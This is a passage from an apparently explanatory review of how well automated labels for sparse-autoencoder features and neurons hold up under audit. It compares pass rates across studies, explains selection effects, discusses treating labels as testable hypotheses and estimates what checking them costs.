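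Adding the last two rows to the *SAEVerbalizer* audit gives 1,288 passes out of 1,795, or 72%. Without the results from Tian and colleagues, the total is 23 out of 448, or 5%. Neither percentage is the pass rate for any real population of labels. The first is high mainly because Tian and colleagues tested the most features and set the easiest standard.

Selection alone can greatly change the share of labels that survive a test. Huang and colleagues started with the highest-scoring 0.6% of labels, so the average label in that collection is probably worse than their results suggest. Tian and colleagues also started with high scores, and removed most features before testing. Ma and colleagues removed candidates that responded to injected tokens. This makes the remaining features harder to explain by individual words, but it did not make them more likely to represent reasoning.

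The failures in these audits also have different causes. A failure in the *SAEVerbalizer* sample may mean that the feature has no clear pattern, in which case no label would have passed. In the sensitivity study, the feature is at fault. For the coffee feature in layer 29, a different label would have solved the problem. Someone deciding whether to rewrite labels or retrain a dictionary needs to distinguish these cases.

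A more useful comparison would apply several standards to the same random sample of features. For each feature, researchers could record whether the strongest examples share a pattern, whether the label describes that pattern, what share of all firings fit the label, and how often the feature fires on new texts that fit it. That would show how many labels fail each standard. Given the BERT study, researchers could also repeat the comparison on several corpora.

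### Were labels only ever hypotheses?

Some researchers would reply that the labels were never guaranteed to be true. According to Ronge and colleagues, a team at Anthropic suggested in 2024 treating automated labels only as hypotheses about what features represent. OpenAI also made a limited claim for its best labels. A score above 0.8 meant that, by GPT-4's estimate, the label "accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". The low precision that Huang and colleagues found doesn't contradict that claim, because they tested far more than the top activations.

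This reply is fair to the people who produced the labels, but the people who use them often don't see the caution. Neuronpedia's entry for "at least 6 months" shows the phrase with no score. Researchers also use labels to choose features before changing a model's behavior, as Wu and colleagues did in their jailbreak experiment. If the label is wrong, they change something they didn't intend to. The *SAEVerbalizer* team treated labels as hypotheses. It inspected a sample, found most of them unreliable and filtered the rest before training on them.

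A hypothesis is also only useful if people can tell what would refute it. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30% of GPT-4-generated neuron labels contain the phrase "related to". One label reads "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". If the neuron fires on "Paris", readers could disagree about whether the label is right. "The token 'coff'" is a better hypothesis than "references to coffee" partly because testing the neuron on the word "coffin" can decide between them.

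How useful a hypothesis is also depends on how often such hypotheses are right. At the rate in the *SAEVerbalizer* sample, someone picking labels at random would have to check about nine to find an accurate one. If an agent did the checking at the $0.39–1.70 per feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid, each accurate label would cost roughly $3–15. Starting with features whose top examples share a clear pattern would cut the number of checks to about two.
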